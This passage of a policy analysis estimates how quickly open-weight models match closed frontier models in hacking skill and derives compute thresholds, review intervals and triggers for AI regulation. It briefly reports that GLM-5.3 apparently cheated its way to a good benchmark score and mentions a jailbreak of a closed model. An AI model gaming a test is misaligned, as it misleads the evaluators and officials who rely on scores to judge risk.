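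The lag method can be checked against Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The table shows when an open-weight model should have matched it under four assumptions.

| Assumption | Expected match |
|---|---|
| General lag of 3 months, from Epoch AI in October 2025 | Early July 2026 |
| Hacking lag of 4 to 7 months, from AISI in July 2026 | Early August to early November 2026 |
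| Hacking lag of 6 to 10 months, from AISI's tests of 2025 models | Early October 2026 to early February 2027 |
| Lag of 4 to 7 months, plus the 7 months by which Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend | Early March to early June 2027 |

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August, within the range estimated from AISI's July figures for exploit writing. Using the 2025 lag would have put the date at least five weeks too late, because open models had been catching up faster since then.

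The last assumption adds seven months, Epoch AI's estimate of the jump. Open models caught up at writing exploits without needing that extra time, although the assumption looked sensible in April. No open model had matched Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's wider hacking index by mid-October, so the assumption may prove more accurate for hacking skill as a whole.

Extending a trend in the lag itself is even riskier. In June, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) drew a straight line through the lag on one benchmark, and the line reached zero around 3 December. The post was partly a joke, and it cautioned that one benchmark gives an incomplete picture, then repeated the exercise on 18. On 3 December, Raschka put the lag at about three months. A company that mostly learns from the leaders' models and methods can shorten its lag, but it would need advances of its own to close the gap completely.

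Some forecasts fail because they leave out a way of getting computing power. The 1995 study of supercomputer controls left out clusters of ordinary computers, and CNAS's projection for developers limited to older chips left out smuggling and rental abroad.

### What the inputs leave out

Estimates of an actor's budget are often little more than guesses, because criminals hide their finances and a government can suddenly decide to spend a hundred times as much. It is safer to calculate the measure's remaining life for several budgets and see which would make the measure pointless. In the central case, the measure would have less than a year left against anyone who could spend more than about $7.7 million.

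K can also be too low for an inexperienced actor, because it usually covers only the final training run. An actor who has to rediscover the method must also pay for much of the experimentation and many of the earlier runs. CNAS put the full cost of a leading model in 2024, including this work, at around $100 million, compared with tens of millions for the final run.

Skill is harder to include in the estimate. CNAS suggests that raising the money for 100,000 chips may be easier than making them work together, and that a lack of engineers may shut some actors out entirely. A rough correction is to raise K. If an inexperienced team wastes half its computing, K doubles, which adds about three months at the central rate and almost nine at 2-fold a year. That correction is too small for a team that can't complete a large run at all, and a team that downloads a finished model doesn't need it. A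 shortage of skill therefore hinders the training route much more than the others.

A shortage of training data is a weak reason to lengthen an estimate. CNAS cited a 2022 study that projected developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. Developers have since made or bought more, and models have kept improving. In hacking, a model can also learn by practice, as GLM-5.3 did. A shortage may be a stronger reason in biology, if the useful data come from slow experiments and their holders keep them secret.

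An estimate based on benchmarks can be too short if a model cheats its way to a good score, as Pogorelec reported of GLM-5.3, or too long if a tester fails to bring out a skill that an attacker would find. CAISI put GLM-5.2's lag at six months overall but four months for hacking, so a general score would have overstated the time available to defenders by half. An analyst should use tests of the particular capability where they exist, and otherwise allow for an error of at least a couple of months.

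### Turning an estimate into dates

A measure is worth adopting only if it will take effect well before it stops working. California could change its threshold in 2027 and apply the new one from January 2028. In the EU, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began two years after the AI Act became law. If a measure would work for 1.8 years from today, a one-year delay uses up more than half of that time, and a two-year delay means it stops working before it takes effect. When an open-weight release is likely in seven months, only a decision by the company or an emergency order is fast enough.

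Emergency orders can do harm of their own. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak. The White House responded with export controls on Fable and Mythos that applied to all foreign nationals, according to the Stimson Center. Anthropic found the rule too complicated to comply with and withdrew both products entirely, so defenders, who had no part in the jailbreak, lost access too.

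If no restriction can last long enough, money may be better spent on defence. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) describes a warning issued that month by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He reads it as an admission that governments can no longer limit AI's hacking skills to people with good intentions. But a restriction that lasts only a few months can still be valuable if defenders have a specific task to finish in that time, as the companies searching for flaws with Mythos Preview did.

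A legislature can set a threshold low enough to allow for delay. If a capability takes C operations today, the law takes D years to come into force, and the next update takes effect R years after that, the threshold needs to be

C / a^(D + R)

With D and R both one year, the threshold for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today needs to be 2.5 × 10^25 if the requirement halves each year, but 10^24 if it falls 10-fold a year. The lower threshold would also cover many harmless models from the start. If an agency updated the threshold every three months, and each update took at most three months, the threshold at the 10-fold rate could be about 3 × 10^25. Faster updates therefore reduce the burden on small developers as well as keeping dangerous models covered.

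Officials can use the same rates to schedule reviews. If they can tolerate a threshold that is up to m times too high, they should update it every ln(m)/ln(a) years. For m = 3, that means every 19 months at 2-fold a year, every six months at 10-fold and a little over every three months at 50-fold. They have to start work on a replacement earlier, by however long it takes to adopt. In the basic example, officials who need a year to replace a measure should start within ten months on the central estimate and within about five weeks on the fast one.

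Some events should prompt a new estimate without waiting for the review:

- An open-weight model gets halfway to the score that marks the capability. GLM-5.2 scored a little under half of GLM-5.3's result on ExploitBench, and it came out ten weeks before GLM-5.3's weights. CAISI took 22 days to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2, so a government that waited for a similar test would have had about seven weeks left.
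- A developer announces that it will publish a model with the capability. Z.ai gave two weeks' notice of GLM-5.3's weights, which is enough to warn people but not to pass a law.
- Someone reaches the capability for much less than the formula predicted for that date. The new cost becomes K, and the analyst should also reconsider a.
- The actor gains money or chips, for example because a government relaxes its export controls.
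- Thieves obtain the weights, or someone publishes a reliable jailbreak for the closed model.
- Several new models in a row score well above the trend, as happened after the first reasoning models appeared.

When officials adopt the measure, they should choose which scores and prices will count as triggers, because once it is in force, the people responsible for it have a reason to treat each new result as an exception.
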